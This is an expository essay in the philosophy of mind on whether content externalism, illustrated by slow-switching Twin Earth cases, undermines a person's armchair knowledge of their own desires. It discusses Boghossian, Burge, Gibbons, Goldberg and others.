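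Gibbons proposes that the history of a particular thought decides what it is about. He imagines that you have two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, who look so alike that you take them for one man. At dinner with your mother's relatives you remember a wedding and say, "Vinnie sure can dance." A week later, with your father's relatives, you remember a party and say it again. Your two beliefs may play exactly the same role in your thinking, but it would be strange to deny that you were talking about different men. By the same reasoning, the traveller wants the local liquid when he asks a Twin Earth waiter for "water", and he wants H2O when he longs to swim again in the "water" of his childhood.

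Some thoughts will have too mixed a history for this. Jane Heal observes that a traveller in his first few days, asked what he means by "water", would mention both what he bathed in last week and what is in his glass now. She suggests that the switch is complete once remembered samples from the new place set the standard for what he calls water. Until then, his concept might cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which one he means. If it covered both, either liquid would satisfy his want, and nobody could accuse him of not knowing which one he wanted.

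Sanford Goldberg tentatively suggests that, by default, we should interpret a traveller's words in relation to where he is now. We might make an exception if he has only just arrived, or if he is reporting a particular event that happened on the other planet.

The choice between replacement and addition affects how well the argument works. On the replacement reading, the traveller has only one of the two concepts at a time, so he can't formulate the possibility he is supposed to exclude. Boghossian answers that a person who has no concept of counterfeiting still doesn't know that her coin is genuine when the town is full of fakes. Anyone who finds that unconvincing can switch to the addition reading, on which the traveller can think both thoughts.

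### The argument for a desire

Boghossian's example is the thought "I have arthritis". Gallegos rewrites it as "I want water", but thirst is a poor test, since externalism may not hold for it. A desire for diamonds is better. Suppose that a man has lived by turns on Earth and on Twin Earth, with its lookalike "diamonds". He has now been on Twin Earth for years, and he says, "I want to give my wife a diamond necklace." If externalism holds for this desire, he wants a necklace of twin diamonds. The argument then goes as follows:

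1. A person knows from the armchair what he wants only if he can rule out, from the armchair, every relevant alternative on which he wants something else.
2. Because of the switches, it is a relevant alternative that he wants a necklace of Earth diamonds.
3. He cannot rule this out from the armchair.
4. So he does not know from the armchair what he wants.

On this argument, the man's belief about what he wants is true but falls short of knowledge. It is true because, whichever mineral he wants, he uses the same concept when he reports the want, so he reports his actual desire. The argument also gives no reason to doubt that his attitude is one of wanting.

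Boghossian uses an analogy to support the claim that introspection can't help. In an imagined currency, all coins look and weigh the same, and a coin's value depends on which mint it came from. Nobody could tell by examining a coin whether it was worth five cents or ten. If the content of a desire likewise depends on the man's past dealings with his surroundings, it seems he could examine the desire as closely as he liked without learning which mineral it was for.

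He adds that the value of real coins is easier to tell because it is stamped on them. But people don't infer what they are thinking from an inner stamp.

### How relevant switches are

Ted Warfield objected in 1992 that switches are normally irrelevant. A driver in ordinary countryside can know that she is looking at a barn without excluding the possibility that it is a painted façade, because nobody puts up façades there. Likewise, people who have never been near a Twin Earth can know what they want without excluding twin desires. Boghossian had granted this, so he had to stipulate that the switches really happen. Warfield replied that the argument then shows only that an externalist could lose armchair knowledge in unfortunate circumstances, not that externalism rules it out.

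Some compatibilists add that conversation affects what is relevant. On this view, called contextualism, the evidence a person needs to count as knowing depends on the standards in force. Looking out of the window is normally enough to know whether it is raining, until a sceptic asks how you know that you aren't dreaming. If slow switching works the same way, people might stop knowing what they want while discussing Twin Earth and know it again afterwards.

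Peter Ludlow argues that slow switches can happen in ordinary life. For example, Americans and Britons swap the names "chicory" and "endive". Suppose that an American who can't tell the plants apart moves to Britain and defers to the people around her about what "chicory" means. After long enough, when she says that she wants chicory in her salad, she wants the plant that Americans call "endive", and she hasn't noticed the change. Ludlow thinks that such switches can happen wherever groups use a word in slightly different senses. Philosophers, for instance, use "pragmatism" for different doctrines in different circles.

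He also argues that frequent switches would affect people who had never undergone one. Where counterfeit coins are common, even someone with a genuine coin has to rule out that it is fake. Likewise, if concepts often switched, everyone would have to rule out that theirs had.

Keith Butler gives examples from the physical environment. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman quotes one about a cola that the same company sells in Europe and the United States, with a difference in composition too slight for ordinary drinkers to notice. Butler says that if externalism is true, someone who has drunk it in both places will have two cola concepts without realizing it. He thinks beers, pizzas and flowers raise the same problem.

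Jackman replies that "Cola X" names a company's product, not a chemical kind. A rival's drink made to the identical formula would not be Cola X, and the European version still is. A drinker's concept would switch only if an unrelated European firm had chosen the same name by coincidence, which must be rare.

He says that merely being in England does not change what an American is thinking of when she uses the word "chicory". She would accept an Englishman's correction, but only because she doesn't know that the two countries use the word differently. He allows that what she is thinking of may change if she talks about chicory a great deal in England and no longer does so in America.

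That answer works for tourists, but it seems to concede the case of emigrants. Some Americans have cooked and shopped in London for thirty years, and they meet Jackman's own condition. Ludlow's step from them to everybody else is doubtful. Counterfeit dimes give people a reason to doubt their dimes, but not their banknotes. Likewise, the confusion over salad greens doesn't obviously make it a relevant alternative that a man who wants a dog wants some lookalike animal.

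Warfield replied to Ludlow in 1997 that the frequency of switches has no bearing on whether externalism and armchair knowledge are compatible. Two claims are incompatible only if they could not both be true. Even if switches were so common that nobody on Earth had armchair knowledge of content, externalism could still be true in a world with fewer switches where people did have it. Ludlow thought it troubling enough if externalists had to give up that knowledge in the actual world.

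Warfield defends compatibility but has to admit that people could lose armchair knowledge of what they want if switching were common among them. Ludlow can no longer claim that externalism by itself rules out this knowledge, only that it does so given how people in fact talk and travel. His claim matters more for the question of whether actual people know their own desires. But to establish it, he would need many more cases like chicory, and cases in which the two groups mean different things, not just slightly different versions of the same thing.

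Giving up externalism might not help. Boghossian considers the view that the content of a thought depends on its causes and effects within the person's own mind. Nobody can tell what something causes just by inspecting it, so the same problem arises. The person must now rule out everyday alternatives, such as having a thought about gin instead of water.

Jackman makes a related point about deference. If Burge's patient had a private concept before he saw the doctor, as Segal thinks, then his concept changed when he accepted the correction. Yet the patient would say he had been wrong about arthritis all along. Segal's view therefore implies that the patient misidentifies what he used to think. This kind of mistake would be more common than the kind caused by emigrating, because people defer to corrections far more often than they emigrate.

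### Knowing a content and telling it from its twin

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens (1994) accept that the traveller can't tell his desire from its twin without investigating his surroundings. They call the ability he lacks comparative knowledge of content. But they deny that he needs it to know the content of his desire.

Anthony Brueckner had explained in 1990 why one might think that the man does need it. His example was a thought about dripping water, but the same reasoning applies to the necklace. If the man knows that he wants twin diamonds, he also knows that he doesn't want Earth diamonds instead. But he doesn't know that he doesn't want Earth diamonds, because everything would seem the same to him if he did. So he doesn't know that he wants twin diamonds.

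One response is that this would rule out a lot of ordinary knowledge. Jackman says that he knows his parents when he sees them, although he couldn't distinguish them from their counterparts on Twin Earth. This is a good reply for people who have never been switched, but it is weaker for the man who wants the necklace, because he has actually dealt with the counterparts he can't distinguish.

Falvey and Owens therefore ask why a relevant alternative that someone can't exclude should destroy knowledge. A plausible explanation is that the person would still believe the same thing if the alternative were true. In a district full of barn façades, a driver looking at a real barn would also have said "barn" in front of a façade, so she is right by luck. The necklace buyer's case is different because, if he had wanted Earth diamonds, he would have reported the want with his concept of Earth diamonds,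 and his report would again have been true. His beliefs about what he wants would change with the facts, even though he can't compare the two possibilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this reply for self-verifying judgments, which are true as soon as someone makes them. "I want a diamond necklace" is not such a judgment, but Gibbons gives an explanation that covers desires. In his view, a conscious thought normally causes a belief that one has it and passes its content on to that belief. Someone who wants the water to be boiling therefore comes to believe that she wants the water to be boiling. Whatever makes her desire about water, whether chemistry or the habits of other speakers, does so before she forms the belief. If her desire had been about twin water, her belief would have been too.

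Gibbons adapts an example from Alvin Goldman to show that this is enough for knowledge. You see a duck on a pond that also has some decoys. You know that you are looking at a duck if the decoys are crude enough that you would have recognized one, but not if they are so lifelike that you would have taken one for a duck. When the decoys are crude, you can know this without having reasoned about decoys or even known that there were any. Boghossian writes as though the traveller would have to reason his way to a conclusion about his own thought. Gibbons thinks that this is the mistake, and that the traveller knows what he is thinking without such reasoning, just as you know you are looking at a duck when the decoys are crude.

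That comparison is slightly generous to the traveller, because he can't sort his desires the way you could sort the ducks from the crude decoys on the pond if asked. But neither of you would have formed a false belief. If knowledge requires only that, the argument's first premise is false, since a person can know what he wants without being able to exclude the alternative in any further sense.

Only the content gets passed on in this way. The belief that the water is boiling and the desire that it should be have the same content, so a person can't tell from the content which attitude she has. Gibbons says he has no account of how people know this. He also can't say exactly which kinds of causation pass a content on. His reply therefore protects the "diamonds" in "I want diamonds", which is the part externalism puts in doubt, but doesn't explain how a person knows that her attitude is one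 of wanting.

Incompatibilists can object to the conception of knowledge assumed so far. Mulnix considers the view that a belief is justified by something inside the believer. The inner state that is supposed to justify the traveller in believing that he wants twin diamonds would have been the same if he had wanted Earth diamonds. She concludes that on this view externalism and self-knowledge are very unlikely to be compatible, because the inner state ought to disqualify false beliefs. But it is not clear which false belief the state fails to disqualify. When the traveller wants Earth diamonds, he doesn't falsely believe that he wants twin diamonds, but has a different belief, which is true.

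Larkin (2002), in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, says that most externalists rely on the claim that people's introspective reports are immune to brute error, which is error that doesn't come from any malfunction or failure of reason. He finds this hard to accept if minds are part of the natural world. He proposes instead that introspection is reliable as a matter of contingent fact, much as eyesight is. On this view, a person can know what she wants without a guarantee against error, and people don't require such a guarantee when they claim to know other things.

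Conceding that people lack comparative knowledge is less of a problem for desires than one might expect, because people often can't recognize what they want when they see it. We would still say that a man knows he wants a gold ring even if he needs a jeweller to test it. The necklace buyer could also rely on a jeweller if he stayed on one planet, but he has a problem when two jewellers with different standards each offer him "diamonds" and he has to choose.

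### Knowing what one wants for a purpose

Parent (2015) argues in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks* that replies in Burge's style leave the slow-switching argument's main question unanswered. They show that a person can know *that* she is thinking that "water is wet", but the argument concerns whether she knows *what* she is thinking. Following Steven Boër and William Lycan, Parent holds that whether someone knows what something is depends on their purpose.

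Talk about wants often works this way. If a shop assistant asks the man what he wants, "a diamond necklace" answers the question. If a mineralogist who buys from both planets asks him, that answer isn't specific enough, and he can't give a more specific one. It would be odd to insist that only one of these conversations shows whether he *really* knows what he wants.

Parent thinks that a person can know what she is thinking, for some purposes, even when the possibility of XYZ is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sceptic who challenges somebody to name anything she knows for certain. She can answer with a self-verifying judgment about her present thought, which is certainly true even if its content is in question. A report of a desire could not serve that purpose, since she might not have the desire at all, but people usually say what they want for less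 demanding purposes. The drawback of Parent's reply is that when the purpose is to tell a content from its twin, the person does not know what she wants. Falvey and Owens had already conceded this in different terms.

Gary Ebbs makes the more radical complaint that the argument undermines itself. A sceptic who uses it has to say something like "if I am on Earth, my word 'water' expresses the concept of water". But if she can't know what "water" means when she says it without investigating her surroundings, she doesn't know what that sentence means either, and so can't be justified in accepting it. Brueckner replied that she can see that the sentence is true whichever planet she is on. Ebbs then described a world in which it would be false, because "Earth" there is the name of the other planet.

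The dispute continued for years without agreement. Even if Ebbs is right, the difficulty affects people who apply the argument to themselves. Someone who knew about both planets and had watched the man travel between them could still ask whether the man knew what he wanted.

### A traveller who learns about the switches

So far the traveller has not known that he was moved, so he has had no reason to doubt what he says. Goldberg asks what happens when the traveller finds out. Suppose somebody tells the man in the jeweller's shop that he has been moved between two planets with different "diamonds", but doesn't tell him when. He says again that he wants to give his wife a diamond necklace, and realizes that this might express either of two desires.

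Goldberg relies on what he calls the principle of knowing identification, under which a person does not know the content of her assertion or belief if she recognizes more than one relevant interpretation of it and has no basis for deciding between them. The man satisfies both conditions. Since the switches are real and he knows about them, nobody can dismiss the alternative as far-fetched. The case also needs no premise about memory, unlike another argument in which Boghossian infers from what a traveller cannot say later that he never knew it.

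Brueckner answered in 1999 that the informed traveller lacks only comparative knowledge. The traveller can't say which of the two minerals his concept applies to, but it doesn't follow that he no longer knows what he wants when he thinks of it with that concept. Goldberg replied that his principle concerns a special situation, in which a person *recognizes* a second relevant interpretation. That person has to be able to exclude it, he argued, even if Falvey and Owens are right that people don't ordinarily need to tell a content from its twin. This holds even on a theory that requires us to exclude only relevant alternatives. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

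Brueckner has a point, because the news gives the man no reason to think that his report is false. By contrast, Sam in Boghossian's example believes that he is clairvoyant and therefore that the President is in New York, despite television pictures that show the President in Washington. Sam is right, and his power is genuine, but his belief is irrational because his evidence counts against it. The man has no such evidence against "I want a diamond necklace", which is true whether he wants Earth diamonds or twin diamonds. He has learned only that it could express either of two truths.

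But that may be enough for Goldberg. Suppose you learn about your two cousins and then find a note in your diary, in your own handwriting, that says "lunch with Vinnie". You know that the note is accurate, that you are having lunch with a cousin, where you are having it, and that he can dance. Still, most people would say you don't know *whom* you are having lunch with, and you would naturally ring somebody and ask. The informed traveller seems to be in much the same position about what he wants, at least if he has to choose between the two stones.

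Goldberg does not claim that his case proves externalism incompatible with armchair knowledge, because the case concerns only people who recognize that their words have a second relevant interpretation. But it does suggest that a person can lose knowledge of what he is thinking by learning something about the outside world, which Descartes would not have accepted.

If the switch replaces the man's old concepts with new ones, he needs to know only which planet he is on and whether he has been there long enough. If he has kept both concepts, he would also have to trace this desire to its source, perhaps an advertisement he saw last week or a promise he made when he got engaged.

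He could also stop investigating and decide that he wants the kind of stone jewellers sell on the planet where he was born. He would then know what he wanted from that moment on, but he would have learned nothing about what he wanted when he walked into the shop.

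## Self-verifying judgments, and why "I want this" is not one

Gibbons holds that a desire normally causes the belief that one has it and passes its content on to that belief. People sometimes form beliefs about their own minds in other ways, so they can be wrong. Burge made the stronger claim that a person cannot be wrong when she makes one of a small group of judgments, whichever planet she is on and however often she has been switched between planets.

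### Burge's proof

Burge started from Descartes. "I am thinking" is true whenever somebody thinks it, because thinking it is a case of thinking. Longer judgments, such as Burge's "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration", can work the same way. He called such judgments basic self-knowledge. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* gives the general condition that making the judgment puts the person into the state she judges herself to be in.

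For a thought about water, the proof runs as follows:

1. Nobody can judge "I am thinking that water is wet" without having in mind the thought that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgment.
2. To have a thought in mind is to be thinking it, whether or not one believes it.
3. So anyone who makes the judgment is thinking the thought that she judges herself to be thinking.
4. Her concept of water occurs only once, in the thought that is part of the judgment. If her surroundings make that thought about water, she judges that she is thinking about water. If they make it about twin water, she judges that she is thinking about twin water.
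5. So the judgment is true on Earth and on Twin Earth, and she doesn't need to know which planet she is on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* compares this to writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet". It also reports Parent's objection to the words "with this very thought". He says that a judgment that refers to itself is tied only to itself, and it doesn't follow that it is tied to the thought about water. But the proof works without those words, because it depends only on the first step, that the smaller thought is part of the larger one.

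Some reports of one's present thinking are not self-verifying. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) cites Rockney Jacobsen's example "I assert what Kant asserted". A speaker who misunderstands Kant can be wrong about this, because the sentence mentions Kant's claim without containing it.

Burge contrasts basic self-knowledge with perception. A driver who judges that she is looking at a barn could have made the same judgment in front of a façade, because the barn is separate from her judgment. But when someone judges that she is thinking that water is wet, that thought is part of the judgment, so nothing could replace it without changing the judgment. In Burge's words, which Kraay quotes, "counterfeit contents logically cannot undermine such self-knowledge".

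### Where the proof stops

The first step still holds if we replace Burge's judgment with "I want to drink water". A person can't make this judgment without having in mind the content of the want, which is that she drinks water. But the second step would now have to say that anyone who has this content in mind wants it to come true. That is false, because people often think about things they dread or don't care about. The runner who reaches for a glass only from habit may think about drinking water and judge falsely that she wants to.

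*Content and Self-Knowledge* makes the same point about "I desire that writing require concentration" and extends it to momentary fears and sudden wants. Boghossian says sudden wants are not "mental performatives", meaning that a person can't produce one just by judging that she has it.

Saying that you want something may sometimes make it true, as when a diner who can't decide says "I want the soup" and so makes up her mind. Boghossian mentions a similar view, that judging yourself jealous can make you jealous, though he doubts it. But even if the diner's words do give her a want, they do so by causing it, and that process can fail. She might say that she wants the soup and find that she would still rather have the fish. Burge's proof rules out such a failure, because a judgment can't occur without its parts.

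The judgment "I want to drink water" contains the concept of wanting, just as it contains the concept of water, but it does not contain a want. One might object that containing the concept is enough to make the judgment self-verifying. Kraay considers a similar reply on Burge's behalf, using the example "I doubt that arugula is tasty", and rejects it as a fallacy of composition, because what is true of a thought's content need not be true of the whole thought. Somebody who judges that she doubts something has to use the concept of doubting, but she can do so without doubting anything.

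Judgments about what one believes are not self-verifying either. Someone who judges "I am thinking that the moon is cheese" is right, but she would almost certainly be wrong if she judged "I believe that the moon is cheese". The proof covers only judgments about what one is thinking, where "thinking" means no more than having something in mind.

The fourth step has a problem too, because it relied on the concept of water occurring only once. A want and a judgment about that want are two states, each with its own content, so the concept occurs twice. The proof doesn't guarantee that the concept has the same content both times. It usually will if Gibbons is right, but this too is only a matter of cause and effect.

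### Wanting, wishing and thinking that one ought to want

Sven Bernecker raised the problem about attitudes in 1996, using belief as his example. As Kraay quotes him, he allowed that compatibilists like Burge can explain how a person knows that it is *p* she believes, but not how she has privileged knowledge that she believes *p* rather than doubts or expects it. Bernecker thought that self-knowledge requires identifying both the attitude and the content.

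The objection is at least as serious for desires. Suppose a woman says that she wants to learn Italian. If she does, she will probably sign up when a cheap class opens nearby. But she might only wish for it, as people wish for a house by the sea, without being inclined to act. Or she might think that she *ought* to want it, because her husband's family comes from Naples. This last state is a belief with more complicated content, since it is about what she should want. In all three cases, she is thinking about learning Italian and may sincerely judge that she wants to.

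If she has mistaken a wish for a want, being right about the content won't reveal the mistake, even if she knows exactly what learning Italian involves. Her husband, who is wondering whether to pay for lessons, needs to know which attitude she has, and Burge's proof doesn't help either of them find out.

Externalism does not create this problem. Even if the content of her state depended only on what was inside her, she could still confuse wishing with wanting. So Bernecker's objection shows that Burge's account is incomplete, but not that a person's surroundings threaten her knowledge of her attitudes.

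Burge's defenders have replied to Bernecker, and to André Gallois and Goldberg, who criticized Burge on related grounds. They say he claimed only that certain self-ascriptions verify themselves because of their self-referential form. They argue that the counterexamples are merely apparent, and that anyone who thinks the claim inadequate to its proper task has misunderstood it.

A referee made a similar complaint to Kraay, saying that Burge meant only to show that externalism and self-knowledge can both be true, and that even a very narrow class of judgments is enough to show this. Kraay grants this but thinks the goal is too limited, because most people in the debate believe that we know far more about our own minds than Burge's judgments cover. The defenders seem right about what Burge proved. If his judgments count as knowledge, externalism doesn't rule out all armchair knowledge of content.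 But a diner answering a waiter needs to know what she wants, not just that she is thinking about soup.

By 1998 Bernecker had changed his mind about what the gap shows. He now defended Burge's account and called privileged access to attitudes one of the "Cartesian superstitions" we must give up if we accept it. Kraay compares this to becoming a sceptic because one argument against scepticism has failed. The comparison is fair, since Burge's argument doesn't apply to most attitudes and so gives no reason to think people lack privileged access to them.

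### How little the proof covers

Boghossian's main complaint in *Content and Self-Knowledge* is that Burge's self-verifying judgments make up very little of what people know about themselves. Burge's account does not explain how people know their standing beliefs and desires, which persist when they are not thinking of them, or their wants and fears of the moment. Even a judgment about a passing thought verifies itself only if it contains that thought. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" is about an earlier thought, so it could be false, however soon after the thought it is made.

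Boghossian regards that last kind of judgment as central to self-knowledge. A thought occurs to someone, and immediately afterwards she knows what it was. If she had made the thought part of a larger judgment, that judgment would have verified itself. But she didn't, so self-verification can't be how she knows.

Burge has given different estimates of how common self-verifying judgments are. Kraay quotes him as calling them, in 1996, a "significant segment" of everyday mental activity and, in 1998, a small subclass of the self-knowledge over which people have special authority. Kraay doubts that anyone could count them, because nobody can observe them in other people, and a person who looks for them in herself is likely to produce more of them. Burge also said in 1996 that an account of self-knowledge had to include judgments about beliefs, intentions and wants, and for these he relied on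 a different idea, entitlement.

Because few judgments are self-verifying, Burge avoids another of Boghossian's objections. Boghossian argues that self-knowledge must be an achievement, based on some kind of evidence. People can decide how much attention to pay to their thoughts, adults report on their inner states better than children do, and everyone is sometimes mistaken or ignorant about their own mind. These facts would be hard to explain if self-knowledge came automatically with judging.

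But as Kraay points out, Burge can say that only his small class of judgments is self-verifying, which leaves plenty of room for error and ignorance about everything else. Boghossian can't object both that the account makes all self-knowledge infallible and that it leaves most self-knowledge out. Only the second objection matters for wants, and Burge's defenders have to accept it.

### A standing desire and a later report of it

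Many of the wants people tell each other about are standing desires. A man may want for twenty years to retire to Cornwall and think about it on only a few evenings. When he tells his wife, he reports a desire that he had before he spoke and would have had even if he had said nothing.

Suppose a woman on Earth wants to leave her daughter a diamond brooch and cares that the stones are real diamonds. She then undergoes a slow switch to Twin Earth, where the jewellers sell twin diamonds. For ten years she doesn't think about the brooch, though she often talks about the local "diamonds". When a solicitor asks what she wants to put in her will, she says, "I want to leave my daughter a diamond brooch."

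*Deference and Self-Knowledge* gives a common version of Burge's reply to the slow-switching argument, that the same external factors determine the contents of people's thoughts and of their judgments about those thoughts. But the woman's desire comes from one planet and her judgment from the other. Gibbons noticed that this version leaves open whether the environment determines the two contents independently. If it does, they might differ, and whether the woman's report matches her desire then depends on what the switch did to her concepts and on what caused the report.

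The first possibility is that the local concept has completely replaced the old one. The content of her standing desire must then have changed too, because she can't want something under a concept she no longer has. She now wants to leave her daughter twin diamonds, and her report is true, although she hasn't noticed the change.

But replacement presumably takes time and may not affect everything at once. Her judgments might take on the local concept first, because she uses it every day, while a desire she hasn't thought about for years keeps its old content. She would then want to leave Earth diamonds to her daughter but judge that she wanted to leave twin diamonds to her, so her judgment would be false.

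If the woman has instead acquired the local concept and kept the old one, her standing desire can keep its content indefinitely, since on Gibbons's view its history determines what it is about. She still wants to leave her daughter Earth diamonds. If that desire causes her report, the report has the same content and is true, even though the solicitor will take her to mean the local stones.

But something else might cause the report. Perhaps the solicitor has just told her that mothers like her usually leave their daughters diamonds, and she concludes that this must be what she wants. Gibbons gives the example of a person who reads Freud and comes to believe that he has a particular subconscious desire. A belief formed this way doesn't inherit its content from the desire. The woman would probably use the concept she has just been using for the solicitor's "diamonds", and so judge that she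 wants to leave her daughter twin diamonds. She is wrong unless the conversation has also given her a new desire.

She may not be able to tell which of these things happened. Gibbons points out that a person might have her date of birth stored in memory but have to infer the season from it. The inference is so simple that she needn't be conscious of making it, so she can't tell by introspection which of the two facts she has stored. Similarly, the woman might think she was saying what she had wanted all along when she had really worked it out from what the solicitor told her.

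This is worse for her report than the conclusion of the slow-switching argument. The man who wanted a diamond necklace had a true belief about what he wanted, and the question was whether he knew it. Her belief may be false. If so, she is wrong about the content of her desire rather than her attitude. She does want to leave her daughter a brooch, but one made with different stones.

Gibbons could reply that he is defending only direct self-knowledge, and that a belief based on evidence is only as good as the evidence. That is reasonable, and the restriction hardly matters for someone who has never been switched, because she has only one concept of diamond to use in both her desire and her report.

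The same thing could happen to an emigrant. Suppose an American who can't tell chicory from endive has wanted since her childhood in Ohio to grow what Americans call "chicory". After thirty years in London she gets a garden and tells her neighbour that she wants to grow chicory. If the old desire prompted the remark, she may be right about what she wants and still get the wrong seeds, because her neighbour uses "chicory" for the other plant. If instead she was thinking of the "chicory" she buys every week in London, and assumed it was the plant she had always wanted to grow, she is mistaken about her desire.

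### Whether a judgment that cannot be false is knowledge

Burge's self-verifying judgments don't have this problem, but the fact that they cannot be false doesn't by itself show that they are knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses that a theorem is true believes something that could not have been false, but she doesn't know it.

A compatibilist can answer that the guesser's method was unreliable, since she might just as easily have guessed that the theorem was false. But a person who judges "I am thinking that ..." will be right whatever thought fills the blank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gibbons and Jessica Brown for the view that this perfect reliability is what justifies such judgments.

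McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, objects that self-knowledge of Burge's kind is too easy to have. He takes an example from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, in which two criminals discuss whether anyone might see them during a robbery. One of them, Perry Smith, remarks that "the ineffable happens". He seems to think "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". His partner, Dick Hickock, complains that Perry is always using words he doesn't half know the meaning of.

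Most people would agree that Perry doesn't know what he is saying as well as he should. Yet he could easily judge "I am thinking that the ineffable happens", and by Burge's proof he would be right. On Burge's account, people lack self-knowledge of their present thoughts only if they can't make such judgments at all, and McCullagh says that this is true only of borderline cases. If self-knowledge were like that, people would have little reason to say that anyone had or lacked it, so they probably mean something else when they say that they know what they think.

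McCullagh's argument suggests that Burge's judgments are knowledge of very little, though it doesn't refute the claim that they are knowledge. *Content and Self-Knowledge* compares them to "I am here now", which also needs no evidence and is true whenever somebody thinks it. A walker lost in fog knows that she is here, but that knowledge doesn't let her tell a rescue team where to look.

McCullagh suggests that different attitudes and speech acts require different amounts of self-knowledge. Perry knows enough to *state* that the ineffable happens, because he is speaking English and his words have their English meanings. But he doesn't know enough to express a belief that the ineffable happens, since what he believes is that the unexpected happens.

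Requests can go wrong in the same way. A diner who thinks sweetbreads are a kind of bun can order them, and the waiter would be right to write down "sweetbreads". The diner can also correctly judge that he is thinking about eating sweetbreads. But few people would say that he wants to eat a calf's pancreas. Burge's patient, who thought he had arthritis in his thigh, at least had many true beliefs about arthritis, whereas the diner has hardly any about sweetbreads. When the diner says "I want the sweetbreads", he gets the content of his desire wrong, even though he has not been moved to a different environment.

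## Knowing what one used to want, and reasoning from it

Burge's proof doesn't cover past wants, because a judgment made today can't contain a want from last year. Yet people often report their old wants, for example to explain a purchase. Boghossian argued that if externalism is true, a person who has been through a slow switch can't say what he used to think. He concluded that the person didn't know what he was thinking before the switch either.

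### The memory argument

Suppose that a man on Earth wants to give his fiancée a diamond ring, and knows that he wants this, but never buys one. After the wedding, a slow switch takes the couple to Twin Earth, where jewellers sell twin diamonds, and the local concept replaces his old one. Years later his wife asks what he had wanted to give her. His memory is excellent, and he answers, "A diamond ring." But he can now use "diamond" only to express the concept of a twin diamond, so he has told her, falsely, that he wanted to give her a twin diamond ring.

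Ludlow set out Boghossian's reasoning in four steps, which Kraay quotes. Applied to the ring, they are:

1. If the man has forgotten nothing, he still knows after the switch whatever he knew before it.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know that he wanted to give her a diamond ring.
4. So he did not know this before the switch either.

Boghossian aimed the argument at Burge's self-verifying judgments. He concluded that they are not genuine knowledge, because the only explanation of the later ignorance is "not that he has forgotten, but that he never knew". But the argument doesn't depend on how the man was supposed to know what he wanted, so if it works, it also refutes Gibbons, who thinks that a desire normally passes its content on to the belief that one has it.

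The argument also avoids Warfield's objection that switches are normally irrelevant. When the man wanted to buy the ring, he had spent his whole life on Earth and had never come across a twin diamond. Whether he knew what he wanted then can hardly depend on a journey he made later. So if he didn't know, neither does anyone else in an ordinary situation, whether or not they ever travel. The argument is valid, so a compatibilist has to reject one of its premises.

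### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Bernecker (2009), in *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, gives a general reason to doubt the first premise: a person can still remember something after misleading evidence has destroyed her justification for believing it. A woman might remember that, at sixteen, she wanted to study medicine. Her brother, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that this was their mother's ambition and that she only went along with it. He is wrong, and her memory is intact. But until she has a reason to reject what he says, she arguably no longer knows that she wanted it.

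Boghossian could reply that nobody has given the man with the ring any misleading evidence. But his own example of the counterfeit coins suggests that a person can lose knowledge without being given any. If forgers flooded a town with fake dimes overnight, a woman could stop knowing that the coin in her drawer was a dime, although she had forgotten nothing and heard nothing about the fakes. The man's circumstances have changed similarly, because he now lives among twin diamonds.

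Brueckner argued against the first premise with a case in which someone loses the concept of chicory in one switch and regains it in another. She then says, truly, that she remembers thinking that chicory is bitter. Brueckner counts this as memory but not knowledge. If she is unaware of the switches, she can't exclude a relevant alternative, and if she has heard about them but doesn't know where she is, she isn't justified in what she says. Kraay objects that she has the right concept only by luck, and that Brueckner can't distinguish a real memory from a merely lucky true statement about the past. That is a fair criticism of the claim that she remembers, but it doesn't rescue the first premise, because the case of the woman who wanted to study medicine doesn't depend on such luck.

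Brueckner also attacked the second premise. In his view, someone who applies the wrong concept to a past thought, and no longer has the right one, has forgotten what the thought was, so Boghossian isn't entitled to stipulate that this person has forgotten nothing. Kraay thinks this confuses forgetting with memory failure in general. We wouldn't say that a patient had merely forgotten what he lost in a botched lobotomy. We are also more inclined to blame people for forgetting than for failures of memory they couldn't control, and a wife who learned about the switch would have no reason to be cross about the ring.

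But Kraay's distinction saves the second premise only by making the first one false. He counts only ordinary failures of memory as forgetting, so the lobotomy patient no longer knows what he used to know but hasn't forgotten it. If forgetting instead includes every failure of memory, the man with the ring has forgotten something, and the second premise is false. The memory argument therefore fails in either sense, even if the old concept has gone.

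Kraay accepts a reply of this sort from Ludlow (1999), who argues that the switch has changed the man's concepts, so he can no longer think something he used to know. But Kraay complains that this reply gives up too much, because nobody who has lost her old concept could remember what she had thought or wanted. Goldberg also replies to Boghossian in *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument* (2005), although in 1997 he had thought the central intuition correct and had tried to restate the argument without its questionable claims about memory.

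### Where a recalled want gets its content

The third premise depends on what a memory is about. Ludlow holds that the time and place of recall determine this, and Michael Tye has a similar view. On this view, the man's memory of wanting a diamond ring would be about twin diamonds, even though he had that desire on Earth.

At first Ludlow claimed that such memories could still be reliable sources of knowledge. Hofmann had objected that a true memory would become false when its owner moved. Ludlow answered that no memory changes from true to false, because a new memory replaces the old one, and each can be reliable in the surroundings where it occurs. This is plausible for general facts. A man who learned on Earth that diamonds are hard will still be right when he recalls it on Twin Earth, if twin diamonds are hard too. But as Kraay points out, a memory of what one was thinking is also a claim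 about oneself, and that claim is false if it uses the wrong concept. If the man now remembers wanting to give somebody a twin diamond, his memory is false, because he never wanted to do that.

Ludlow later conceded that some of these memories are literally false, but he thought them useful. Someone who learned on Earth that it is possible to drown in water will recall on Twin Earth that it is possible to drown in the local liquid, and will be safer for it. A false memory of a want can be useful too, although it would mislead a biographer. If the man still regrets the ring, his memory will lead him to a local jeweller, who can sell him one that his wife will like just as much.

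Burge thinks memory normally preserves both the content of the thought it recalls and the person's commitment to it, through a causal link to that thought. The man would then remember having wanted an Earth diamond, although he uses the local concept when he looks in shop windows. On this view he can know what he wanted, so the third premise is false. He must have kept the old concept for this to work, but Burge said in 1998 that he had always assumed this in stories about switching.

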